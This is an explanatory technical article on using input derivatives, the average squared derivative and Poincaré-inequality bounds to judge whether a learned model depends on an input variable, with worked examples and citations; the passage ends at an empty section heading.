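# Using input derivatives to tell which variables a learned function depends on

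## What does it mean for a learned function to depend on an input variable?

A machine learning model is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns a prediction. A training procedure fits the function to examples, and the result may depend on every number in the list or on only a few. An input derivative is the rate at which the prediction changes when one of those numbers changes slightly. If the function does not depend on a number, that rate is zero. Researchers in statistics and machine learning have based many methods on this fact. Some rank variables or test them for significance, others train models to drop inputs they do not need, and others produce the heat maps that often accompany image classifiers.

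People ask whether a variable matters for different reasons, and they don't all mean the same thing by the question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of checking whether a model that reads X-rays predicts disease from a watermark on the image. An auditor may need to verify that gender or race does not influence a model's decisions, which *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) lists among the purposes people expect explanation methods to serve. A biologist may care little about the model and want to know which genes drive a response. Someone refused a bank loan wants to know what counted against the application.

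### Functions, gradients and data

A learned function f takes inputs x = (x_1, …, x_d). Each x_j is an input variable, called a "feature" in much of the literature. In an example from Haufe and colleagues, a neural network predicts outcomes for patients in critical care. Here x_1 might be a patient's age, x_2 the presence of an earlier illness, and f(x) the predicted risk of death. Training adjusts the network's parameters until f(x) comes close to the recorded outcomes. After training, f is fixed, and anyone with access to the model can evaluate it at any input.

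The partial derivative of f with respect to x_j compares the output at x with the output after a small step h in x_j alone, per unit of step, as the step shrinks to nothing:

∂f/∂x_j (x) = lim (h → 0) [f(x_1, …, x_j + h, …, x_d) − f(x_1, …, x_j, …, x_d)] / h.

For a linear function f(x) = w_1x_1 + … + w_dx_d + b, the partial derivative with respect to x_j is the weight w_j at every input, as *Structured nonlinear variable selection* (2018) notes. For other functions, it varies from one input to the next. The gradient at x is the list of all d partial derivatives at x.

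Software obtains the gradient of a neural network by backpropagation, which is the chain rule applied in reverse order. The network is a sequence of simple steps. The software evaluates them once at x and stores the intermediate values, then works back from the output, multiplying by the derivative of each step and adding up wherever several paths meet. Take a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = b_0 + Σ_k b_k ψ(z_k), with z_k = c_k + Σ_j a_kj x_j,

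where ψ is a smooth nonlinear function and a, b and c are the trained parameters. The backward pass multiplies b_k by ψ′(z_k) and then by a_kj, which gives ∂f/∂x_j = Σ_k b_k ψ′(z_k) a_kj. Training already runs this pass to find the derivatives with respect to the parameters, and continuing it to the inputs yields the whole gradient at once. Horel and Giesecke (2019), in *Significance Tests for Neural Networks*, accordingly describe input derivatives as more or less a by-product of fitting, which standard packages supply.

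The data distribution is the probability distribution that inputs are drawn from, and its support is the part of input space where data can occur. The support may be far smaller than the set of inputs for which f returns an output. For example, a medical risk model will return a score for a four-year-old with a thirty-year history of diabetes, and an image classifier will label random static.

### Dependence, and four questions about it

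The function f depends on x_j on a region if the region contains two inputs that differ only in x_j and have different outputs. If there is no such pair, f does not depend on x_j there. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, define this lack of dependence equivalently as the existence of a function g of the remaining variables that gives the same output as f at every input. One such pair proves dependence, but on a continuous region, checking finitely many pairs and finding no change in output does not prove independence. A claim about dependence must also specify the region, because a function such as max(0, x_1) depends on x_1 among positive values but not among negative ones.

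With the region stated, the loan applicant, the biologist and the auditors turn out to be asking four questions:

1. Does the trained model use x_j anywhere in the input space?
2. Does it use x_j on realistic inputs, meaning on the support?
3. Does the true relation between inputs and outcome depend on x_j, whatever the model does? If it does, x_j is a relevant variable.
4. How much did x_j contribute to one particular output?

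*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives a two-variable linear example in which different meanings of "depend" lead to different answers. X_1 follows a standard normal distribution, X_2 is an exact copy of X_1, and the outcome Y is noise independent of both. The model is f(x) = x_1 − x_2.

This model depends on x_1 somewhere, since f(0, 0) = 0 and f(2, 0) = 2. But real data all lie on the line x_1 = x_2, where the output is always 0 and no two points differ in x_1 alone, so f does not depend on x_1 on the support. The true relation does not involve x_1 either. The contribution of x_1 to a single output depends on the convention used to define it. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) discusses a common convention for linear models, in which a variable's contribution is its weight times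 its value minus its mean, or weight × (value − mean). At the input (2, 2), x_1 contributes +2 and x_2 contributes −2, while at (0, 0) both contribute 0.

The "no" for realistic inputs depends on the definition used. At every point of that line the partial derivative with respect to x_1 equals 1, because it compares the point with neighbours that lie off the line. *Semi-Supervised Deep Sobolev Regression* (2024) defines a variable as irrelevant to f, relative to a distribution, when its partial derivative is zero with probability one. Under that definition x_1 matters here, but under the definition by pairs it does not, because with an exact copy x_1 cannot change alone without leaving the support.

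Even if nobody would train x_1 − x_2 as a model, adding a multiple of it to a good model changes no predictions on data where X_1 = X_2. Raskutti and colleagues give an example with X_1 = X_2 = Y. The functions x_2 and ½x_1 + ½x_2 differ by ½(x_1 − x_2), and both predict Y perfectly, but only the second depends on x_1. No amount of data from that distribution can determine which is the true relation.

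### Model use and the true relation

Even without exact copies, "the true relation" needs a definition. *Nonparametric Sparsity and Regularization* (Rosasco, Villa and colleagues, 2012) takes it to be the regression function, the average outcome at each input, and calls the variables on which it depends relevant. Others have defined relevance differently. *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem* (John, Kohavi and Pfleger, 1994) tests four definitions from the literature on an example with five yes-or-no variables. The outcome is "yes" when exactly one of X_1 and X_2 is "yes", X_4 is always the opposite of X_2, and X_5 is always the opposite of X_3. One definition makes all five variables relevant, and another makes none relevant. The other two make only X_1 relevant, although predicting the outcome also requires X_2 or X_4. The paper instead proposes two degrees of relevance.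 X_1 is strongly relevant because removing it lowers accuracy. X_2 and X_4 are weakly relevant because each helps when the other is missing.

A variable's importance to a model can most easily differ from its importance in the world when the variable is weakly relevant. *AttributionLab* (2023) trained a classifier on two images, one per class. Each image had one shape in the centre and another at the edge, and either shape was enough to tell the classes apart. The trained model classified both images correctly. It still scored 100% when shown only the edge shapes, but fell to 50%, which is chance, when shown only the central shapes. The model had therefore learned to classify the images without using the central shape.

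Haufe and colleagues raise a harder objection by questioning the very idea of a model "using" a variable. Suppose X_2 is independent of the outcome Y, and X_1 = Y − X_2. The model f(x) = x_1 + x_2 then recovers Y exactly. Changing x_2 alone from 0 to 1 in the model's input raises the output by 1, so f depends on x_2. But raising X_2 by 1 in the world lowers X_1 by 1, so the output doesn't change. In this model, x_2 only cancels the disturbance that X_2 causes in X_1. Haufe and colleagues argue that a protected attribute may likewise get a high importance score only because the model removes that attribute's influence from other variables.

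This is a good reason to distrust the loose word "use", but it doesn't affect the definition of dependence, which concerns edits to the input of f. Predicting how the output changes when the world changes also requires a causal account of how the inputs arise.

An auditor therefore has to decide which question a rule or a worry is about. A flat ban on using a protected attribute covers the model's behavior on every possible input. The worry about the watermark is about the model's behavior on realistic images, with and without the mark. Even a model that doesn't depend on an attribute by the strictest test can treat groups differently. Demographic parity, a common standard of fairness, requires predictions to be statistically independent of the attribute, and Chen and colleagues point out that a linear model may depend on a sensitive variable through correlated ones even after its designers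 leave that variable out. The biologist, by contrast, wants credit to go to every informative gene, including genes that a particular model doesn't use. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, the informative genes are the 40, out of 1,000, that determine a drug response.

The applicant's question, about contributions to one output, is the furthest from dependence. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model of five-year mortality on four variables that did not include body mass index. One widely used kind of attribution score was still nonzero for body mass index, because it is correlated with variables in the model.

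### When the derivative is zero everywhere

Derivatives give an exact criterion for dependence. Let f be differentiable on a box, meaning a region in which each variable ranges over its own interval independently of the others. Then, on the box, f does not depend on x_j exactly when ∂f/∂x_j is zero everywhere. Follain and Bach (2023) state this equivalence under "mild regularity assumptions" in *Nonparametric Linear Feature Learning in Regression Through Regularisation*.

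If f does not depend on x_j, then f(x_1, …, x_j + h, …, x_d) − f(x) = 0 for every step h that keeps the point inside the box, so the ratio in the definition of the derivative is always 0, and so is its limit.

Suppose instead that the derivative is zero everywhere on the box, and take any two inputs x and x′ that differ only in x_j. The straight segment between them lies inside the box. By the mean value theorem there is a point ξ on that segment with

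f(x′) − f(x) = ∂f/∂x_j (ξ) · (x′_j − x_j) = 0.

The two outputs are equal. Since the pair was arbitrary, f ignores x_j.

Because the region is a box, the segment stays inside it. If the region had a gap, the segment might cross it, and f could change inside the gap while its derivative was zero at every point of the region. Differentiability matters less. Many networks use max(0, z) in place of a smooth ψ and have kinks where no derivative exists. Along any line, such a network is continuous and made of finitely many straight pieces. If the derivative is zero wherever it exists, every piece is flat, and because the network is continuous, all the pieces have the same height.

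### Why one point is not enough

The criterion requires the derivative to be zero at every point, which is a much stronger condition than being zero at one point. For example, f(x) = x² depends on x, but its derivative at x = 0 is zero. A step of h from 0 changes the output by h², so the ratio of the output change to the step is h²/h = h, which approaches 0 as h shrinks. The derivative is zero there because the curve is level at its lowest point, even though any step away from 0 changes the output.

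A second variable can hide a dependence more thoroughly. The function f(x) = x_1x_2 has derivative x_2 with respect to x_1. When x_2 = 0, the derivative is zero, and no change to x_1, however large, changes the output. When x_2 = 5, increasing x_1 by 1 increases the output by 5. Someone who tested the function only on inputs with x_2 = 0 would wrongly conclude that it doesn't depend on x_1.

Raskutti and colleagues arrange these cases in a hierarchy. If f does not depend on x_j over the whole space, then it does not depend on x_j in a neighbourhood of any point, and if it does not depend on x_j in a neighbourhood of a point, its derivative with respect to x_j is zero at that point. Neither converse holds. The derivative of x² is zero at 0, but x² varies in every neighbourhood of 0. Similarly, max(0, x) is constant in a neighbourhood of x = −1 but not over the whole space.

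A nonzero derivative at a single input proves that the function depends on x_j. If ∂f/∂x_j is 0.3 at some point inside the box, a small enough step in x_j changes the output by roughly 0.3 times the step, so two inputs that differ only in x_j give different outputs. A zero derivative at one input doesn't settle the question, because the derivative may be nonzero elsewhere. The natural approach is therefore to compute the derivative at many inputs and combine the results, squaring each value first so that positive and negative slopes cannot cancel.

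## How does the average squared derivative measure dependence?

The average squared derivative of f with respect to x_j, or D_j for short, is the mean of the squared partial derivative over a chosen distribution of inputs:

D_j = E[(∂f/∂x_j (X))²].

Here X is a random input from that distribution, and E is the average over X. The square root of D_j is a typical slope in x_j. If √D_j is 0.3, a small step h in x_j changes the output by a root-mean-square amount of about 0.3h.

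A square is never negative, so D_j can be zero only if the partial derivative is zero with probability one. If the distribution covers a whole box and the derivative is continuous, then D_j = 0 means the derivative is zero everywhere on the box, so f does not depend on x_j there.

### Why the slopes are squared

Without the square, positive and negative slopes cancel. On the interval from −1 to 1, for example, the slope of x² runs from −2 to 2 and averages 0. The average slope of a function f between a and b is (f(b) − f(a))/(b − a). So if an input is uniform on an interval and independent of the others, the signed mean depends only on the function's values at the two ends of the interval, which are both 1 for x².

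Engineers met the same problem in sensitivity analysis, the study of how a computer simulation's output responds to its inputs. In 1991 Morris proposed moving one input at a time by a fixed, fairly large step and averaging the resulting changes in output, each divided by the step size. This average can misrepresent an input whose effects have mixed signs, and in 2007 Campolongo and colleagues replaced the changes with their absolute values (*A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings*, 2025). Sobol’ and Gershman had meanwhile suggested averaging true derivatives. Sobol’ and Kucherenko then studied the average of the squares in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures and their link with global sensitivity indices* (2009). Engineers call D_j a derivative-based global sensitivity measure, or DGSM. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*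 (Kucherenko and Iooss, 2014) lists applications to river floods, oil reservoirs and biological systems.

The mean absolute slope also avoids cancellation. Sobol’ and Kucherenko note that it never exceeds √D_j, and that D_j is at most C times the mean absolute slope if no slope exceeds C in size. So when slopes are bounded, one measure is zero exactly when the other is. Sobol’ and Kucherenko consider the two equivalent in practice, except that D_j also gives an upper bound on the share of the output's variance that involves x_j. Horel and Giesecke give two more reasons to use the square: it is differentiable at zero, unlike the absolute value, and it separates large slopes from small ones more clearly.

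The mean absolute slope, D_j and the largest slope can rank variables differently. Suppose one variable has slope 1 at every input, and another has slope 10 on 1% of inputs and slope 0 elsewhere. Their mean absolute slopes are 1 and 0.1, their largest slopes are 1 and 10, and D_j equals 1 for both. Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2023), in *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks*, place all three measures in one family, defined by raising the absolute slopes to a power α, averaging them, and taking the α-th root. The mean absolute slope has α = 1, √D_j has α = 2, and the largest slope is the limit as α grows. They recommend plotting the result as a function of α, because a single average can give a low score to a variable with large slopes at only a few inputs.

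The signed mean is still worth keeping beside D_j, because D_j equals the square of the signed mean plus the variance of the slope. Neural-network researchers were already using input derivatives in the mid-1990s to find inputs they could remove. *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2020) describes an R package that reports the mean and standard deviation of the slopes, along with their "mean squared sensitivity", which despite its name is a square root, an estimate of √D_j. In the paper's demonstration, the outcome is X_1² − 0.5X_2 plus noise, with an unused third input. The slopes for X_1 have a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 2. Those for X_2 stay close to −0.5, and for X_3 both the mean and standard deviation are near 0.

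According to the package's documentation, a large standard deviation suggests a nonlinear effect. An interaction between variables can also produce one. In the product x_2x_3, the slope with respect to x_2 is x_3, which varies across inputs even though the product is linear in x_2 for any fixed x_3.

### An example with eight variables

Horel and Giesecke tested the measure on a function they had written down themselves:

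f(x) = 8 + x_1² + x_2x_3 + cos(x_4) + exp(x_5x_6) + 0.1x_7.

The eight inputs are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and x_8 does not appear in the formula. Horel and Giesecke generated 100,000 training examples, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the outcomes, and trained a network with one hidden layer of 25 units.

We can find the exact values of D_j for the function itself with a little calculus, using the fact that x² averages 1/3 over the interval from −1 to 1.

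- For x_1 the slope is 2x_1, so D_1 = 4 × 1/3 ≈ 1.333.
- For x_2 the slope is x_3, so D_2 = 1/3, and by symmetry D_3 = 1/3.
- For x_4 the slope is −sin(x_4), and the average of sin² is 1/2 − sin(2)/4, so D_4 ≈ 0.273.
- For x_5 the squared slope is x_6² exp(2x_5x_6). Averaging over x_5 leaves x_6 sinh(2x_6)/2, and averaging that over x_6 gives cosh(2)/4 − sinh(2)/8, so D_5 ≈ 0.487. By symmetry D_6 is the same.
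- For x_7 the slope is always 0.1, so D_7 = 0.01, and for x_8 it is always 0.

The table lists these values alongside the signed and absolute means for the same function and the estimates Horel and Giesecke computed from their trained network.

| Variable | Signed mean slope | Mean absolute slope | D_j, exact | D_j, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 | 0 | 1 | 1.333 | 1.31 |
| x_2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.332 |
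| x_3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.331 |
| x_4 | 0 | 0.460 | 0.273 | 0.267 |
| x_5 | 0 | 0.543 | 0.487 | 0.480 |
| x_6 | 0 | 0.543 | 0.487 | 0.479 |
| x_7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0101 |
| x_8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0000042 |

The signed mean misses every relevant variable except x_7, which has the smallest slope of the seven. The mean absolute slope and D_j rank the variables in the same order, but x_1 scores 10 times as high as x_7 by mean absolute slope and 133 times as high by D_j.

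The network's value for x_8 is tiny but positive, so at least one of the squared derivatives is positive and the network depends on x_8, although the true relation does not. The network's typical slope in x_8 is √0.0000042, or about 0.002, a fiftieth of its slope in x_7. If the slope kept that size and sign, moving x_8 across its whole range would change the prediction by 0.004, less than half the standard deviation of the noise. Nothing in ordinary training on noisy examples makes the weights on x_8 cancel exactly. Deciding whether such a value is evidence that a variable is relevant requires a significance test.

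Horel and Giesecke also retrained the network without each variable in turn and recorded how much the loss rose. The rise was largest for x_5 and x_6, at 0.130 each, followed by x_2 and x_3 at 0.112, and was only 0.089 for x_1. The two rankings differ because D_j measures how steep the function is, while the rise in loss reflects how much the output changes. The term x_1² is steep near the ends of the range, but it only varies between 0 and 1.

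In a more extreme case, adding the fine ripple 0.01 sin(1000x_8) to the example function changes the output by at most 0.01 but raises D_8 from 0 to about 50. In *Global Activity Scores*, Yue and Ökten (2025) replace derivatives with differences between outputs at points further apart. In their experiments, this identified influential variables more reliably when the function was noisy and gave comparable results when it was not.

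### Units and the choice of distribution

D_j changes with the units of x_j. If a model takes age in months instead of years, one unit is a twelfth as long, so the slope is a twelfth as large and D_j is 144 times smaller, even though the predictions are the same. Changing the units can change the size of D_j but not whether it is zero, so *NeuralSens* advises users to normalise the inputs before comparing variables.

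Dividing a variable by its standard deviation multiplies its D_j by its variance, which can change how the variables rank. *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures* (Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues, 2012) reports results for a standard test function with 20 inputs, where the second input is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.1 and the eighth is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Their raw D_j values were 2,857 and 1,826. Multiplying by the variances, 0.01 and 1/12, gives about 29 and 152, which reverses the order. The new order agrees with the share of the output's variance that involves each input, which was 3% for the second and 16% for the eighth.

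Even after standardising, D_j depends on the distribution used for the average. For x², D_j is 4/3 if x is uniform between −1 and 1, about 0.013 if x is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, and 4 if x follows a standard normal distribution. Horel and Giesecke leave the choice open and mention a uniform average over all or part of the input space, as well as the distribution of the data. An auditor enforcing a flat ban on an attribute should average over every input the model accepts, while an auditor concerned only with realistic inputs should use the data distribution. A value of D_j is hard to interpret without the distribution and the units.

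### Estimating D_j from data points

Nobody can usually compute the average exactly for a trained network, so in practice one takes it over a finite sample. The data-point estimate is

D̂_j = (1/n) Σ_i (∂f/∂x_j (x^(i)))²,

where x^(1), …, x^(n) are the sampled inputs. The procedure is short:

1. Draw n inputs from the chosen distribution, or take them from a dataset.
2. At each input, evaluate the network and run one backward pass to get all d partial derivatives.
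3. Square each partial derivative and store it under its variable.
4. For each variable, average the n stored squares to get D̂_j.
5. For each variable, compute the standard deviation s_j of the n stored squares. The standard error of D̂_j is s_j/√n.

The squaring has to come before the averaging. If software averages the gradients over a batch of inputs first and then squares the result, it returns the square of the signed mean, in which positive and negative derivatives can cancel.

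The calculation takes n backward passes, however many variables there are. A model with several outputs, such as a classifier with one score per class, needs n passes for each output of interest. According to Kucherenko and Iooss, computing all the derivatives at one point takes no more computation than four to six evaluations of the function. Without backpropagation, one has to change each variable slightly in turn, which takes d + 1 evaluations per point. Lamboni and colleagues did this for 20 inputs at 10,000 points and needed 210,000 evaluations. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so this method would take 150,529 evaluations for a single image.

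The standard error shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many points. For x_1 in the eight-variable function, the squared slope 4x_1² has a standard deviation of about 1.19. With 1,000 points the standard error is 0.038, or 3% of the true value, and with 100,000 points it is 0.0038. The network's 1.31 is about six of these smaller standard errors below the true value of 1.333. The random choice of points is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, and the trained network must be slightly flatter in x_1 than the function it approximates. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) notes that evenly spread "quasi-random" points are another efficient option when the input distribution is known.

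This standard error measures only the variation due to the choice of points, with the network held fixed. It excludes differences between training runs and between the network and the true relation.

The formula also assumes that the points were not used to fit f. Horel and Giesecke used their training set, which was probably harmless because their network had 251 parameters and 100,000 training examples. A more flexible model can have different slopes at its training points than elsewhere. The risk is greatest when the training loss includes a penalty on the derivatives at those points, because training then directly lowers the values used in the estimate. Rosasco and colleagues, who use such a penalty, warn that it may not be stable enough where data are sparse, and they add a second penalty on the function as a whole. Fresh points avoid the bias, just as a test set gives a fairer measure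 of error than the training set. They are also easy to obtain, since the calculation uses only inputs and the model, not outcomes.

A ReLU unit, max(0, z), has no derivative at its kink, z = 0, so software has to supply one by convention. *NeuralSens* uses 0. If the inputs vary continuously, the convention makes no difference, because a random point almost never lands on a kink. It can matter when many inputs share an exact value, such as black pixels coded as 0. For example, f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, −x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. But at x = 0 the convention makes both terms contribute 0, and backpropagation returns 0. If 30% of the data have x = 0, the estimate of D_j is 0.7 instead of 1.

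### Dependence on rare inputs

Random sampling can miss a dependence altogether. Suppose a loan model uses an applicant's age only when income is in the top 0.1%. In a random sample of 1,000 independent applicants, the chance that none falls in that group is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. When that happens, every sampled derivative with respect to age is zero, so the estimate is zero. Its standard error is also zero because the stored squares do not vary, which makes the estimate look exact.

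Suppose the slope within the group is 100. Then D_j is 0.001 × 100² = 10, which is larger than any value in the eight-variable example. A sample of 1,000 gives an estimate of 0 if it contains nobody from the group (probability about 37%), 10 if it contains one person (about 37%), and 20 if it contains two (about 18%). The estimate is right on average, but its true standard error is about 10, as large as D_j itself.

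A sample needs about 3,000 points to have a 95% chance of including at least one applicant from the group. By the same arithmetic, if n independent points all have a zero derivative, we can say with 95% confidence that the derivative is nonzero on less than about 3/n of the distribution. This limits how common the dependence is, but not how strong it is where it occurs, or how large D_j is.

The curves that Pizarroso and colleagues propose can expose a rare, steep slope if the sample contains one, because the largest slope is then far above the average. They can't help if every sampled point missed the steep region. Sampling the suspect region directly is more effective. A thousand applicants from the top 0.1% of incomes would have an average squared slope of 10,000, and multiplying by the group's share of 0.001 gives a contribution of 10 to D_j. But someone has to suspect beforehand that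 the model uses age at high incomes.

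## When does a zero or a small value show that a variable does not matter?

Suppose we knew D_j exactly, by averaging over the whole distribution, and it was zero. The slope in x_j would then be zero at essentially every input that can occur. Whether this means the model ignores x_j depends on the shape of the function and on where the data lie.

### What a zero requires

Rosasco and colleagues name two conditions, a continuous derivative and a connected support (one that is all in one piece). If a continuous derivative were nonzero at some point of the support, it would also be nonzero in a small neighbourhood of that point. That neighbourhood has positive probability, so D_j would be positive. A zero D_j therefore means that the derivative is zero at every point of the support. With a single input, a connected support is an interval, and a function whose derivative is zero throughout an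 interval is constant there.

Their counterexample has one input x, uniform on the intervals [−2, −1] and [1, 2]. The outcome is −1 on the left interval and 1 on the right. The function that takes these two values predicts perfectly and has slope zero at every data point, so D = 0, although x determines the outcome. The function changes only between the intervals, where there are no data points to contribute to the average.

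With two or more inputs, a zero derivative everywhere on a connected support does not guarantee that the variable doesn't matter. For example, a U-shaped support might have one arm at x_1 between −2 and −1, another at x_1 between 1 and 2, and a base joining them. If x_2 is the height above the base, and f is x_2² on the left arm, −x_2² on the right arm and 0 on the base, then f is smooth where the arms meet the base and its derivative in x_1 is zero everywhere on the U. Yet at height 1, moving from the left arm to the right changes the output from 1 to −1. To rule this out, every line parallel to the x_j axis that meets the support must do so in a single interval, as it does when the support is a box.

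For data with gaps, Rosasco and colleagues also suggest allowing only functions that are constant everywhere if they are constant on any interval. Polynomials, sums of Gaussian curves, and networks with tanh units all have this property. Any such function that separates the two intervals has a nonzero D, but D can still be very small. The function tanh(5x) is within 0.0001 of the right answer at every data point, and its D is about 0.00000004. In the eight-variable example, the trained network's D_8 was about 100 times larger, even though the true function does not contain x_8. A threshold on D_j that discarded x_8 would also discard x, the only input that matters in the two-interval example.

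### Steps, trees and discrete inputs

A model that outputs 1 for people over 40 and 0 for everyone else has slope zero at every age except 40, where the slope is undefined. Decision trees consist of such steps, and random forests and boosted trees combine many trees, so D_j is zero for every input of these models. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) recommends changing the input by a fixed amount instead and recording how the prediction changes. If ages are uniform between 20 and 70, adding five years moves 10% of people past the threshold. The spread of the recorded changes roughly indicates how many people crossed. The same problem arises with classifiers if one differentiates the final label, which is a step function, instead of the score behind it.

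A function with no jumps can still vary even if its slope is zero almost everywhere. The Cantor function, which Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2016) mention in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, climbs from 0 to 1 in this way. They therefore require that integrating a function's slope recovers its changes. Networks built from max(0, z) meet this requirement despite their kinks.

When an input is discrete, its derivative can be zero even though the variable matters, or large even though it doesn't. If a yes-or-no variable is coded as 0 and 1, the slope at 0 describes how the function changes at inputs such as 0.01, which never occur. The function 3x² − 2x³ rises from 0 to 1 between the two codes, but its slope is zero at both, so D = 0. The function x(1 − x) is 0 at both codes, but its slopes there are 1 and −1, so D = 1. Switching the variable's value and comparing the outputs is a better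 test.

### From small slopes to small effects

Trained networks rarely give an exact zero. When D_j is merely small, we want to know how much of the variation in the output could still be due to x_j. The total effect T_j measures this. Hold all the other inputs fixed, find the variance of the output as x_j alone varies, and average that variance over the other inputs:

T_j = E[Var(f(X) | all inputs except X_j)].

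When the inputs are independent, this is the part of the output's variance that involves x_j, alone or with other variables. Dividing it by the total variance gives the total Sobol index.

A Poincaré inequality connects variance to slopes. For a function g of one variable, it has the form

Var(g(X_j)) ≤ C · E[g′(X_j)²],

where C depends on the distribution of X_j but not on g. The smallest C that works for every g is called the Poincaré constant. Roustant and colleagues apply the inequality to one input at a time:

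1. Fix every input except x_j. What remains of f is a function of one variable, so its variance is at most C times its mean squared slope.
2. Average both sides over the other inputs. The left side becomes T_j and the right side becomes C · D_j.

The result is T_j ≤ C · D_j. This argument works only if the inputs are independent, because x_j must have the same distribution, and so the same C, whatever values the other inputs take.

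Lamboni and colleagues list the constants for common distributions. For a uniform variable between a and b, C = (b − a)²/π², and for a normal variable with standard deviation σ, C = σ². The normal bound is exact when the function is a straight line. A straight line over a uniform variable has variance (b − a)²/12 times its squared slope, so the bound is 12/π², or about 1.22, times the true variance.

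In the eight-variable example, each input is uniform between −1 and 1, so C = 4/π² ≈ 0.405. The function's variance is 0.356. The table compares the exact total effects with the bounds.

| Variable | Total effect T_j | Share of variance | Bound C · D_j |
|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 | 0.089 | 25% | 0.540 |
| x_2, x_3 (each) | 0.111 | 31% | 0.135 |
| x_4 | 0.019 | 5.4% | 0.111 |
| x_5, x_6 (each) | 0.130 | 37% | 0.197 |
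| x_7 | 0.0033 | 0.9% | 0.0041 |
| x_8 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because variance that comes from an interaction counts towards both variables.

The bound is useful for x_7 because it limits the variable's share to 1.1% of the variance. Roustant and colleagues suggest treating a variable as unimportant when the bound is below, say, 5%. For x_1, the bound is larger than the variance of the whole function, so it is uninformative. The two measures also rank the variables differently. D_j is largest for x_1, while the total effect is largest for x_5 and x_6 and is also larger for x_2 and x_3 than for x_1.

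In the trained network, D_8 was 0.0000042, so the bound implies that the total effect of x_8 is at most 0.0000017. This is less than 2% of the variance of the noise that Horel and Giesecke added to the outcomes. The network depends on x_8, but the dependence is negligible for prediction.

Whether 5% is a sensible cutoff depends on the purpose. A loan model might approve half of all applicants and let age decide the outcome for one in 1,000. The decision is 0 or 1, so its variance is 0.25 overall and can't exceed 0.25 within the affected group. The total effect of age is then at most 0.00025, or 0.1% of the variance. That is small enough for an engineer simplifying a simulation to ignore, but not for an auditor enforcing a ban on any use of age.

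### Why gaps in the data weaken the bound

The counterexample with two intervals does not contradict the inequality, because no finite C exists for that distribution. Roustant and colleagues make the same point with uniform data on (0, 1) and (2, 3).

C grows without limit as the share of the data in the gap between −1 and 1 shrinks to zero. Suppose a small fraction ε of the data is spread evenly across the gap, and let g be −1 on the left interval, 1 on the right, and a straight line between them. The line has slope 1, so the mean squared slope of g is ε, while its variance is 1 − 2ε/3. C must be at least the variance divided by the mean squared slope, which is about 1/ε. C is therefore at least 99 with 1% of the data in the gap, and at least about 10,000 with 0.01%.

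Normal clusters never leave the gap completely empty, but the data between them thin out quickly. For two equally likely clusters with standard deviation 1, the same ramp shows that C is at least 43 when their centres are 6 apart and more than 31,000 when they are 10 apart. *Sampling from multi-modal distributions with polynomial query complexity in fixed dimension* (2025) proves that C grows at least exponentially with the square of the distance. So when the data fall into well-separated groups, even a tiny D_j may be compatible with a large effect.

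This also limits a possible fix for discrete inputs. Johnson shows in *Convergence of the Poincaré constant* that adding a little normal noise to a discrete variable makes its C finite. But a balanced yes-or-no variable with noise of standard deviation 0.1 forms two clusters ten standard deviations apart, and its C is still more than 300 in the variable's own units, compared with a variance of about 0.26. The noise also produces inputs such as 0.3, which have no meaning for a yes-or-no variable.

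### Large slopes with small effects

The inequality gives only an upper bound on a variable's total effect, so a large D_8 does not show that x_8 matters. The ripple 0.01 sin(1000x_8) raises D_8 to about 50, which makes the bound about 20. The ripple's variance is 0.00005, roughly 400,000 times smaller than the bound. Increasing the frequency raises D_8 further without changing the ripple's effect.

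Random noise inflates slopes estimated from differences between nearby outputs, much as a very fast ripple would. Yue and Ökten tested a function of ten inputs whose exact D_j run from 9 to about 108, using steps of 0.001. If every evaluation carries independent noise with standard deviation 0.01, the difference quotient has extra variance of 2 × 0.01²/0.001² = 200, which adds the same amount to every D_j. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the extra variance is 20,000, and in their experiment D_j no longer identified the important inputs. Backpropagation through a fixed network avoids this problem because the network's output has no random noise.

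A smooth function can mislead as well. Yue and Ökten revisit an example by Sobol’ and Kucherenko with four inputs, uniform between 0 and 1:

f(x) = Σ_i (x_i − ½) + 50(x_1 − ½)(x_2 − ½)⁵.

The total Sobol index is 0.289 for x_1 and x_2 and 0.237 for x_3 and x_4, so the four inputs matter about equally. But D_2 is 3.26, while D_1, D_3 and D_4 lie between 1 and 1.22. D_2 is larger because the fifth power is nearly flat in the middle of the range and very steep at the ends, and squaring the slope gives the ends more weight.

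Comparing D_j values with one another can also make an important variable look unimportant. In a simulation of a 14-node power network, Yue and Ökten divided each D_j by their sum. The share for node 4 was at most 0.003%, yet node 4 had the second-largest total Sobol index, 0.22. A tiny share only means that some other input had a far larger D_j. The bound for a normal input uses σ² · D_j, and the standard deviation at node 4 was 23.9, so its D_j is multiplied by about 571.

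To show that an effect is large, one needs a lower bound. Kucherenko and Song (2016), in *Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol' Sensitivity Indices*, derive several. The simplest, for a normal input, is σ² times the square of the signed mean slope. Together with the upper bound it gives

σ² · (mean slope)² ≤ T_j ≤ σ² · D_j.

D_j is the squared mean slope plus the variance of the slope, so the gap between the two bounds is σ² times that variance. The bounds determine the total effect closely when the slope is nearly constant. When positive and negative slopes average to zero, as they do for x² on a standard normal input, the lower bound is zero and uninformative.

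### Sharper bounds

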